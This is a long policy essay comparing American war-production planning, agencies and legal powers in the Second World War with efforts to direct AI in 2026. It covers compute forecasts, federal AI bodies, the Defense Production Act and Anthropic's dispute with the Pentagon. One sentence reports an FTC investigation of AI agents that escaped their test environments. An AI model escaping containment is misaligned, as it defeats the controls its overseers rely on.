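| February | 47 | | 40 in 1942, 60 in 1943 |
| March | 62.6 | 110.1 | 40 in 1942, 60 in 1943 |
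| September | 55 | 97, including unfinished work from 1942 | 45 to 47 in 1942, 75 to 80 in 1943 |
| October | | 97, including unfinished work from 1942 | 75 in 1943 |
| November | | 80.1, after the military's revision | |

Nathan and May told Nelson in March that the goals were "wholly impossible" and offered a list of cuts, which they admitted were arbitrary. They expected the damage from an excessive program to go beyond unfilled orders. Builders would use steel for new plants that would then have no steel to work with, and factories would make components for weapons that nobody could finish. By September some of this was happening. Output of easy items was well ahead of schedule, while many harder items and components were well behind.

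The committee conceded that a goal somewhat beyond reach could spur people to work harder. Such a goal would do no harm if officials controlled production closely enough to keep parts and finished weapons in balance, but no such controls existed. Nathan also thought there was no real program to control, only a set of claims from separate agencies. He asked for a supreme war production council in which people responsible for strategy, production and social policy would set the goals together.

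General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, had replied by September 17. He agreed that production needed better scheduling but expressed "complete disagreement" with the rest, and recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men." He wrote that the data were unreliable and that the differences among Kuznets's estimates were too small to justify changing every goal. He preferred to trust the president, Nelson and officers who knew something about production over a board of "economists and statisticians" with no responsibility for it.

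Somervell had a reasonable point about the margin of error. Without the unfinished work from 1942, the 1943 program exceeded Kuznets's estimate by only about $10 billion, or roughly an eighth. The economists' own ceiling for 1943 had also risen from $60 billion to at least $75 billion in six months, although higher prices may account for some of the increase. But Somervell admitted that the 1942 goals would probably be met three months late, and the unfinished work would then add to the 1943 program. May's separate count of materials in October also showed copper 26 percent short and aluminum 14 percent short.

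The WPB took up the report on October 6. Kuznets proposed a limit of $75 billion for 1943. He put aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies at about $49 billion, so if Roosevelt would not cut those, everything else would have to fall from $48 billion to $26 billion. Kuznets suggested that officials could achieve the same result by postponing deliveries, which would meet less resistance than openly cutting the goals.

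On October 13 the board decided to tell the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that the country could not complete the whole program. Six days later Nelson sent them the $75 billion figure and asked which parts could wait until 1944 with the least damage to the war. According to HistoryNet, the military accepted that goals should not be far above the estimated maximum output, and Nelson agreed to a new system for rationing metals involving both officers and civilians.

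On November 26 the Joint Chiefs submitted a revision that cut the 1943 program by about 14 percent, from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion. Equipment for the ground forces fell by $3.9 billion, aircraft by $3.7 billion, the Navy by $3 billion, Lend-Lease (supplies for allies) by $2 billion and military construction by $1 billion, while miscellaneous items rose by $0.8 billion. Nelson had asked for a larger cut, but the new total was almost exactly at the top of Kuznets's September range.

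Kuznets was pleased with the cut but worried that much of it had fallen on goods that industry could make fairly easily. The aircraft program still called for three times as many planes as in 1942, and the goal for merchant ships had risen to 19 million tons. He was right to worry about aircraft. American factories built about 86,000 planes in 1943, against a revised goal of about 107,000. But shipyards roughly met their goal, delivering about 19 million tons, which shows how far a general estimate can be from the result in a single industry.

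His forecast for 1942 as a whole held up well. In September he had expected output to fall $8 billion to $10 billion short of the goal, and Time later reported that Nelson put the shortfall at $9 billion. Nelson's totals included pay and food, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

The review of Lacey's book credits the economists with showing that a major invasion of Europe had to wait until 1944. They did make the material case for waiting, but the Allies had already decided in July 1942 to land in North Africa, which took troops and ships away from an invasion of France. It is also hard to know how much production the cut saved. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that munitions may have been slow to arrive in 1942 mainly because new plants take time to build, and revising the goals could not have changed that.

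The military had also neglected transport in its estimates. Each soldier sent abroad in the First World War had needed 7.9 tons of cargo space, and Somervell assumed at least 10 for the Second. In December 1942 two of the committee's analysts calculated that available shipping would allow almost 2.5 million soldiers overseas by the end of 1943. With those needed at home for defense and training, that made an army of 5.1 million, but the Army planned for 7.8 million. The extra 2.7 million men would be neither fighting nor working in factories. Colleagues objected that the Army would need replacements for casualties and might have other reasons to recruit early. The committee never settled the question, and the Army kept growing.

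### What a state would count for AI

A government that wanted to direct AI could measure its needs in chips, megawatts, trained staff, or model capabilities. Chips and megawatts fit the wartime method well when the job is to run a model that already exists. Suppose an agency wants 200,000 copies of a model to search public software for security flaws at once, and each chip can run 20 copies. The agency needs 10,000 chips and perhaps 1,000 spares. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, all 11,000 would need 16.5 megawatts. These numbers are invented, but a lab could supply real ones for its own model.

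Requirements for AI chips would soon be out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (November 2026), it estimated that the capacity of all the chips sold to date to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are better at this work. An order for 10,000 chips could therefore provide several times too much capacity by the time the chips arrive, or too little if the newest model needs more computing for each task. A requirement would have to name the model and the type of chip, as well as the date.

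Staff are harder to include in the formula. A planner can estimate how many technicians a data center needs, but doubling the number of researchers in a lab does not halve the time needed for a given advance.

Planners cannot convert a required level of AI capability into a list of inputs as they can an order for tanks. For example, nobody can write a bill of materials for a model that can find any serious flaw in the software controlling a power grid. Labs can predict fairly well how a model's average error on its training task will fall as they add computing power and data, but they cannot tell from that average when the model will be able to do a particular job. A better training method may reduce the computing required by a large factor, while a failed run can use months of chip time and produce nothing of value. The managers of a factory that has delivered 100 tanks know roughly what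 the next 100 will require, but a lab developing a capability for the first time is doing something closer to designing the tank.

Planners also have to estimate losses and reserves differently for AI. An army needs thousands of tanks because each can be in only one place and the enemy destroys some of them. A trained model can be copied without limit, so the state needs to train it only once. Planners must instead estimate how many chips are needed to run the copies and how much spare capacity to hold for a crisis. Models become obsolete rather than wearing out. If a state orders a certain level of capability, an adversary may surpass that level before the training run ends. The Planning Committee had a milder version of this problem in September 1942, when it complained that the services were still claiming materials for weapons that combat had shown to be outdated.

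### How well forecasts of AI have done

If capability cannot be calculated from inputs, planners will depend on forecasts, which have been both too high and too low. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, published predictions he had commissioned from professional forecasters. They expected the best AI system to score about 13 percent on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, by the end of June 2022, but by then a Google model had scored 50 percent.

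*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, was too optimistic over a much shorter period. It predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs. The best published scores in early August were about 75 percent.

A forecast of physical capacity did better. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected in *Situational Awareness* that the largest AI training cluster would draw about one gigawatt in 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2, at 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. Aschenbrenner was projecting in factors of ten, which left a lot of room for error. Still, a data center takes long enough to build that outsiders can follow its permits, power contracts and equipment orders, but they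 may not see an improvement in training methods until a lab releases the model.

Forecasts of computing power can also fail when the growth rate changes. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of chips sold was growing roughly sixfold a year in 2023. A planner who assumed two more years at that rate would have expected a 36-fold increase, but at the later rate of 2.5-fold a year, the increase would be about sixfold. The forecast would be about six times too high, a much larger error than the one Somervell and Kuznets disagreed over.

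Kuznets's answer to uncertainty was to have officials review the goals at least once a quarter. For AI, officials could set firm requirements for computing capacity, power and staff by a certain date, estimate a range for what the resulting models might be able to do, and revise both as new models appear. They could also apply his feasibility test by adding up what the labs, cloud companies and government agencies each plan to use and comparing the total with the chips, electrical equipment and power likely to be available. For this, companies would have to disclose plans they now treat as secret. The total would also have to include ordinary customers' use, or officials would repeat the military services' mistake of treating their own needs as the whole program.

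## Choosing who is in charge

In October 1942 Nelson had to ask the Joint Chiefs to trim their program, although an executive order had already made him the final authority on war production. His position was weak partly because of how Roosevelt had divided authority since 1940, and partly because of a decision he made himself.

### One director, the military or a board

Baruch spent the interwar years arguing for a single civilian executive with whatever power the job required. The government would freeze prices, and his bureau would decide who got scarce goods. Landon-Lane and Rockoff note that the idea appealed to New Dealers, who thought the Depression had discredited markets, and to a press and public that wanted somebody in charge. But the plan made the war economy depend on one person's judgment, and a president who disagreed with him would have to dismiss him or give way.

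Military control would have put the people who knew the weapons best in charge. They were also the biggest customers and had little reason to protect the supply of farm machinery or railroad parts. A board with seats for business, labor, farmers and consumers would have had broader support, but its members could have deadlocked, leaving only the president to decide.

Roosevelt, who had already set the Army's plan aside, chose something close to a board. When reporters pressed him in December 1940 to name one head of production, he said there was no need for a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat." He argued that the Constitution allowed only one president, and that the services, management and labor should share in running production. The arrangement also suited him because officials with overlapping jobs had to bring their disputes to him.

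### Five agencies in three years

| Body | What it could order | What it could not order | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Defense Advisory Commission, May 1940 | Could hold up large defense contracts and, from late 1940, grant priority ratings | Had no command over the Army or Navy, and no chairman | Only the president could settle its disputes |
| Office of Production Management, January 1941 | Priority ratings and the rationing of some scarce metals | Could not place contracts or set prices | It fought over civilian goods, and too many orders carried the top rating |
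| Supply Priorities and Allocations Board, August 1941 | The division of materials among the services, allies and civilians | Could not place contracts, and relied on the Office of Production Management to carry out its decisions | Its lines of command crossed, and war came |
| War Production Board, January 1942 | Production and procurement policy for every agency, and bans on civilian products | Did not control prices or manpower or, in practice, what the services bought | Its chairman could not win disputes with the services |
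| Office of War Mobilization, May 1943 | Directives to any war agency | Ran no programs of its own | Congress replaced it in 1944 with a similar office that also planned the return to peace |

The Advisory Commission had seven members. Knudsen handled production, and Sidney Hillman, the leader of a clothing workers' union, handled labor. At the first meeting Knudsen asked who their boss was, and Roosevelt answered that he supposed he himself was. The members were nominally advisers, but they quickly hired staffs that became the core of the later agencies.

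Roosevelt appointed two heads of the Office of Production Management, Knudsen as director general and Hillman as associate director general. When people asked which of them was in charge, he said the question was irrelevant. The secretaries of war and the navy sat with them on the office's council. In April 1941 Roosevelt gave civilian supply to a separate office under Leon Henderson, an economist who also handled prices. Both offices then had a plausible claim to decide how much to cut car production. That July Henderson announced that he would cut it by about half, while Knudsen's office was discussing a much smaller cut with the manufacturers.

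The Supply Priorities and Allocations Board was supposed to end such disputes. Vice President Henry Wallace chaired it, and Nelson, then a Sears executive working in the Office of Production Management, became its executive director. Nelson and Knudsen were now each other's superiors, because Knudsen sat on the board Nelson reported to, while Nelson gave the board's orders to the Office of Production Management, which Knudsen ran.

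Roosevelt finally named a single head of war production in January 1942, about five weeks after Pearl Harbor. Executive Order 9024 put Nelson over war procurement and production and made his decisions final. The other members of the WPB could only advise him. Knudsen went to the War Department as a lieutenant general to speed up production. On paper, Nelson now had much of the authority Baruch had recommended, though Roosevelt kept price control separate and soon gave manpower to another agency.

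### Nelson's agreements with the Army and Navy

The new order left the buying with the services. Bokel and Clark's *Acquisition in World War II* describes the WPB as having full responsibility for contracting while the military departments had the power to procure. An order of December 1941 had also let the services skip advertising and competitive bids, so they could commit money very quickly, and they had thousands of officers whose job was to do so.

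Nelson could have moved those officers into the WPB, which would have made it something like a British ministry of supply. Instead he agreed with the War Department in March 1942, and with the Navy in April, that the WPB would set general policy and divide materials, while the services would decide what they needed, place the contracts and supervise the contractors. The WPB was short of staff, and reorganizing military purchasing in the worst months of the war might have interrupted purchasing for a while. Another reason was that the services would have to answer for any weapon that failed.

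The agreements weakened Nelson because a contract creates demand as soon as someone signs it. The contractor orders steel, hires workers and perhaps starts a new plant. If the services signed contracts needing 130 tons of copper when only 100 existed, the WPB could only choose which contractors would go short, and it would then take the blame for the delay. Nelson could have taken the power back, since the executive order still stood, but that would have meant an open fight with the secretaries of war and the navy.

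The Army soon wanted more control, and in May 1942 Somervell proposed that the military chiefs decide how materials were divided and direct the WPB's work. Nelson refused. By autumn each side believed the other was trying to take over its job.

The agreements' effect on munitions output is harder to judge. They helped the services accumulate the orders that Kuznets found infeasible. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the agreements deprived Nelson of the crucial tool, but they doubt that a weak WPB explains the slow start of production. Bokel and Clark concede problems with scarce materials and hoarding but still judge that the system generally worked. A stronger chairman would probably have prevented some waste but not the delay while new plants were built.

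### How Eberstadt came to be dismissed

In September 1942 Nelson tried to repair relations by hiring Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who was running the Army and Navy Munitions Board. As a vice chairman of the WPB, Eberstadt took charge of dividing materials and designed the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed metals. Nelson also hired Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric, as a second vice chairman to oversee production schedules.

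The two jobs overlapped because scheduling the production of an aircraft engine required knowing what metal its maker would get, while dividing the metal sensibly required knowing the schedule. Both men wanted authority over the WPB's industry divisions, which dealt directly with manufacturers. The Army and Navy backed Eberstadt, whom they trusted, and were suspicious of Wilson's plans to supervise their production. Early in February 1943 Nelson moved most of the divisions from Eberstadt to Wilson.

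The service secretaries then urged Roosevelt to replace Nelson with Baruch. James Byrnes, a former Supreme Court justice who ran economic policy from the White House, supported them, and Roosevelt agreed to offer Baruch the job. Baruch, who was 72, asked for time to consider and fell ill. Nelson heard of the plan and on February 16 demanded Eberstadt's resignation, then gave Wilson wide authority over the WPB's daily work. This made Nelson look decisive, and Roosevelt kept him. When Baruch came to the White House to accept, Roosevelt talked about other things and never mentioned the offer.

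After Eberstadt's dismissal, the metals plan went ahead largely as he had outlined it, on a trial basis in April and as a requirement from July. By then it needed experienced administrators more than its designer, so dismissing him may have been less of a blunder than it can seem from most accounts of the mobilization, which make him their hero. The quarrel did more damage to Nelson, because people in Washington had seen that the services could go over his head and nearly have him removed.

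In May 1943 Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization, placed it over all the agencies, and put Byrnes in charge. Members of Congress had been pressing for such a body. Byrnes worked in the White House with a very small staff. He concentrated on settling disputes among the people running production and did not try to run it himself. The office worked better than its predecessors, probably because Byrnes did not compete with the agencies he was judging and because they assumed that the president would support him. The country got something like a single head of mobilization only after three years, when munitions production was close to its peak.

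### The dollar-a-year men

The WPB and its predecessors needed people who understood industry, few of whom already worked in the government. Several hundred executives came to Washington while their companies kept paying their salaries. Federal law generally barred agencies from accepting free labor, so the government paid many of these executives a dollar a year. The practice dated from the First World War.

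These men knew which plants could make what, how long a machine tool took to deliver, and whom to call when a part was late. Such people were hard to recruit even in wartime. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's files on the metals plan deal almost entirely with staffing, because so few people with experience of controlling materials would come to Washington full time. They think this shortage may help explain why the plan did not start until the middle of 1943.

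Critics objected that the men had two employers. Senator Harry Truman's committee, which investigated the defense program from 1941, criticized the practice in January 1942 and argued that even an honest executive would tend to see the war from his own industry's point of view. Critics pointed to 1941, when carmakers kept building cars in large numbers and officials from industry resisted adding steel capacity that might stand idle after the war. In March 1942 Robert Guthrie, who handled textiles and other goods at the WPB, resigned and accused colleagues from business of delaying the conversion of factories to war work. Owners of small firms complained that large ones got the contracts.

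Nelson told Truman's committee that he could not do the job without these men, since many could not live on a government salary. The committee disliked the answer but let him have his way. The WPB tried to keep executives out of decisions that directly affected their companies. That rule could prevent a man from awarding his employer a contract, but it did little about a steel executive who sincerely believed that the country had enough steel mills. This kind of bias was probably more common than corruption. The War Resources Board, a panel made up largely of executives, had told Roosevelt in 1939 that steel and aluminum needed no expansion, and both ran short.

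### Who could direct AI in late 2026

No official in Washington has authority over AI comparable to Nelson's on paper. Several departments have parts of it.

| Body | What it can do about AI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Directs the agencies through executive orders; its budget office sets rules for how civilian agencies use and buy AI | Has little power over companies without a law behind it |
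| Pentagon | Buys AI for the armed forces and can exclude a supplier | Relies on models that companies own |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Decides which models have dangerous enough hacking abilities to need special handling | Companies submit models voluntarily |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI finds | Companies join voluntarily |
| Homeland Security | Orders civilian agencies to secure their computers | Mostly advises private firms |
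| Commerce | Reviews leading models and controls exports of chips | The reviews are voluntary |
| Energy | Runs the national laboratories' supercomputers and the Genesis Mission | Does not control the private labs' data centers |

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, sets out the fullest recent division of the work. It makes the Treasury, the Pentagon's NSA and Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly responsible for testing how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this arrangement to create a compulsory license.

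Commerce has only a consulting role in that scheme. But *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Commerce officials manage the existing voluntary reviews and have used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These reviews may be separate from the process in the June order. If so, a lab with a new model has at least two places to take it. Commerce's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026).

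The Department of Energy's role comes from the Genesis Mission order of November 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Order Launching 'Project Genesis' to Accelerate AI Science and Research*, the first tasks are to find federal computers that could support the program and to catalog data for AI research. These tasks resemble the Army's factory surveys, but they mainly cover what the government already owns or can use.

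In October 2026 Trump appointed a group, the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate all this. The week before, he had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." The group's leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group has no budget or legal authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*).

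The group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to advise the president. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the group began by asking the president's science advisers for a report on AI's risks to cybersecurity, its biological and other dual uses, and keeping models under control. Kupor told Curi that the group might recommend dividing regulation among several agencies.

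### Where the split of 1940 has returned

The Super Intelligence Force most resembles the Advisory Commission of 1940. Its leaders have other jobs and cannot give orders to one another's departments, and it is unclear who is in charge. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, says Clayton leads it. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names Clayton and Ferguson as its heads, and Stan names all four men. Curi calls Clayton the new AI czar and Kupor a co-chair. Roosevelt caused similar confusion in 1941 when he put both Knudsen and Hillman in charge of the same office.

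The leaders' other duties also conflict. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their test environments, while the force is supposed to coordinate the government's dealings with those companies. A similar conflict arose in 1941, when Henderson was trying to restrict the carmakers while Knudsen needed their cooperation.

Nelson's problem has returned as well, because the Pentagon still decides what AI it buys and from whom. In February 2026 the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Yet the Commerce Department has been reviewing Anthropic's models with the company's cooperation. Toh and Mullins (2026) write in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the military has struggled to remove Anthropic's Claude models from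 important systems. A coordinator who cannot overrule the Pentagon on contracts would have trouble offering any lab a consistent policy.

The comparison is limited because Trump's officials disagree about the aim itself, while in 1940 nearly everyone in these agencies wanted more weapons and argued about how to get them. Curi describes one camp, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that has encouraged some oversight of new models, and another, including Michael, that fears oversight will slow the companies down. Reorganizing the agencies would not settle this disagreement. Divided authority also does much less harm while the government is mostly reviewing models and buying services than it would if officials had to take computing time from one user and give it to another.

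Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was the nearest equivalent to Byrnes until November. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* calls her the undisputed manager of AI policy for the previous eight months, when she coordinated the departments involved. The new force reported to her and Trump. On November 6 Trump announced that she would move to another role, and *Susie Wiles, First-Ever Female Chief of Staff at the White House* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Stephen Miller is replacing her. Byrnes also depended on the president's trust, but his office had a written mandate that a successor could take over. If Wiles coordinated AI policy mainly through personal influence, Miller will have to build his own.

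Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent alternative, a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would create it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits. It had not become law by early December. A department would have a basis in law and the prospect of its own budget and staff, which the Super Intelligence Force lacks. But the bill is meant to restrain AI, whereas the WPB existed to get more out of industry. The new secretary could also end up in the same position as Nelson unless Congress gave the department some control over what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies buy.

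### AI company staff in government

As far as the public record shows, the dollar-a-year men have few modern counterparts, and most come from investment or the wider technology industry. Kupor was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and Michael was an executive at Uber. David Sacks, an earlier AI czar, is a venture capitalist who served as a special government employee, a status that lets people work for the government part-time and keep outside jobs. The White House gave him ethics waivers in 2025 to let him work on AI policy while keeping some related investments.

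In the closest match, the Army commissioned four technology executives into its Reserve in June 2025 as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it. They included Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and senior executives from Meta and Palantir, who kept their company jobs. The government's Tech Force program also recruits technologists for temporary posts, and the June 2026 order directed Kupor's office to expand its hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

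It is unclear how many people from the frontier labs work in government, or which decisions they take part in. The government would need many more of them if it began directing AI, since few people outside the labs know how to run a large training project. It would also have fewer companies to draw on than Nelson had. He could ask a steel executive to work on copper, but almost anyone who has recently trained a leading model comes from one of a handful of firms and would have to help decide how the government treats that firm's competitors.

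## Legal powers to compel a company

An official put in charge of an industry can only ask companies to cooperate unless Congress has set penalties for refusal. Congress granted the power to compel companies piecemeal during the Second World War. The main law the government would use against an AI company today, the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950, repeats some of the wording of the wartime laws.

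### The draft bills and the wartime statutes

The interwar planners already had one strong law, Section 120 of the National Defense Act of 1916. In wartime, or when war was imminent, it let the president place an order with any suitable factory and put that order ahead of the factory's other work. If the owner refused, the government could take over the plant, paying fair compensation, and the owner could go to prison. In September 1918 the War Department used its powers to take over Smith & Wesson, the gunmaker, after the company rejected a ruling on its treatment of union members.

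The draft bills went much further and would have given the president power over prices, priorities, business licenses and conscription as soon as war broke out. In the late 1930s Senator Morris Sheppard and Representative Lister Hill put most of these powers into a single bill. It never passed, and Congress instead granted the powers one law at a time.

| Date | Law | Power it gave the president |
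|---|---|---|
| June 28, 1940 | Public Law 671 | Put Army and Navy orders ahead of private and export orders |
| September 16, 1940 | Selective Training and Service Act, section 9 | Place compulsory orders in peacetime and seize plants that refused them |
| May 31, 1941 | Amendment to Public Law 671 | Extend priority to allies' orders, and allocate scarce materials |
| October 16, 1941 | Property Requisitioning Act | Take military equipment, machinery and materials, with compensation |
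| March 27, 1942 | Second War Powers Act | Allocate materials and facilities, with criminal penalties for violators |
| June 25, 1943 | War Labor Disputes Act | Seize plants and mines that labor disputes had interrupted |

The seizure clause of September 1940 was an amendment to the bill for the first peacetime draft. Its supporters argued that a country willing to conscript men should be willing to conscript factories, and few members of Congress wanted to vote against the amendment in an election year.

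The Second War Powers Act mattered more from day to day, because it was the legal basis for the WPB's priority ratings and allotments. It let the president allocate scarce materials "upon such conditions" as he thought necessary, and the Supreme Court interpreted this power broadly. In *Steuart v. Bowles* (1944), the Court upheld an order cutting off fuel oil to a Washington dealer who had broken the rationing rules, reasoning that the power to allocate oil included the power to withhold it from dealers who wasted it. The Court added that cutting off a dealer for reasons unrelated to distributing oil would be a different case.

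### Montgomery Ward

The government seized dozens of plants, mines and transport companies during the war, usually because of a labor dispute and rarely because an owner refused to make weapons. In the first large case, six months before Pearl Harbor, soldiers broke a strike at North American Aviation's bomber plant in California. The company's managers kept running the plant, and the Army left within a month.

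Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company in Chicago, was a much harder case. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested the New Deal. When the company's union contract expired in December 1943, Avery refused to extend it, arguing that the union no longer represented most of the workers. The National War Labor Board, which settled wartime labor disputes, ordered him to extend the contract until the workers could vote. He still refused, and in April 1944 the workers struck.

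Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to take over the Chicago properties. Avery refused to leave his office, so two soldiers carried him out in his chair, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it. The union won its election in May and the government returned the properties, but the company still refused to accept the board's rulings. In December 1944 Roosevelt sent the Army into its stores and warehouses in seven cities.

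The lawsuit that followed depended on whether Montgomery Ward's business counted as "production." The War Labor Disputes Act covered facilities equipped for "manufacture, production, or mining," and the company mostly sold goods. A federal district judge ruled in January 1945 that selling was not production, so the seizure was illegal. An appeals court reversed him in June by two votes to one, reasoning that goods had to reach people before they could help the war effort. The Army left in October, after Japan's surrender, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case as moot.

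Avery lost control of his stores for most of a year under a statute that may not have covered them. The same could happen to an AI lab that the government seized in an emergency. Congress wrote its industrial laws for factories and materials, and the emergency might end before a court decided whether those laws cover a data center that answers queries.

### Youngstown

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to take over most of the country's steel mills as steelworkers were about to strike. Truman relied on his general authority as president and commander in chief rather than on a statute. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against him, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

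Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and the president's power to command the armed forces did not extend to taking private property to keep factories running at home. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting presidents seize plants in labor disputes and decided against it.

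Lower courts and later justices have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought the president's power was strongest when Congress had authorized an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when he acted against what Congress wanted. He put the steel seizure in the last category. For AI, the main effect of *Youngstown* is to shift the argument to the text of statutes, because a president who wants to direct a lab has to find a law that covers the order or get Congress to pass one.

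The Selective Service Act of 1948 still lets the president place a compulsory order for "articles or materials" for the armed forces and take over the plant if the company fails to fill it. Truman did not use this procedure when he seized the steel mills in 1952. It is unclear whether an AI model counts as an article. The Montgomery Ward case raised a similar question about whether a wartime seizure law written for producers covered a retailer.

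### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) had seven titles when Congress passed it in September 1950. The powers to requisition property, control wages and prices, and settle labor disputes lapsed in 1953. Titles I, III and VII remain in force.

Title I contains the powers of compulsion. The president can require a company to perform a defense contract before its other contracts, and to accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. He can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities," under wording close to that of 1942. Before using these powers to control the general civilian distribution of a material, he must find that the material is scarce, essential to defense, and not obtainable otherwise without serious disruption. Willful violators face a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A lab could easily absorb the fine, so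 the threat of prison for its executives is the stronger deterrent.

*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes the routine power in Title I of the Act from the untested one. The government regularly uses its right to have its orders filled first, including orders for software. It has barely used its allocation power since it rationed metals in the Korean War, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

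Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government make loans, guarantee them, buy output in advance and pay for equipment in private plants. Title VII contains supporting powers, including the power to demand information from companies. President Joe Biden used that power in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. President Donald Trump revoked the order in 2025.

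Presidents have used the Defense Production Act (DPA) for purposes less and less related to war. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the law has become a general tool for subsidizing favored industries. The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) describes a use closer to the original purpose. In June 2026, Trump turned to the DPA after the war with Iran ran down American munitions stocks.

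The act's main powers are temporary, and Congress had last extended them to the end of September 2026. They appear to have survived that date, but it is unclear under what law or until when. In October the administration announced new action under Title III, which is among the parts that expire. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) describes plans to spend up to $150 million on refineries and fuel storage. On October 22, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum authorizing purchases and financing to expand petroleum capacity. The president's lawyers therefore presumably believe Congress renewed Title III, but this is indirect evidence, and it is weaker for Title I, which these actions did not need. A lab that received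 a compulsory order now would first have to check whether the power behind it was still in force and whether Congress had changed its terms.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government came closest to using Title I on a frontier lab in February 2026. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

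American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic allowed military users to do some things it forbids ordinary customers to do, such as offensive hacking. The contract always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI would attack without a human decision. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these prohibitions and could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon accepted these terms for two years and gave the company a top secret facility clearance.

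In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other limits but kept those on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons alone, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with large amounts of data about Americans. The Pentagon held that the law already set the limits on military operations and a supplier should not add its own.

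On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to comply. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

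The government chose to exclude Anthropic rather than compel it. On February 27 Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. On March 3 the government issued formal designations under two procurement laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in two courts. It sued in both on March 9.

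Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the measures on March 26 while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under the other law, declined on April 8 to suspend that designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI during an active war. The two courts then reached opposite results. The right-hand column summarizes the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

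| Question | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Which law applied? | A provision dating from 2010 on national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a supply-chain risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
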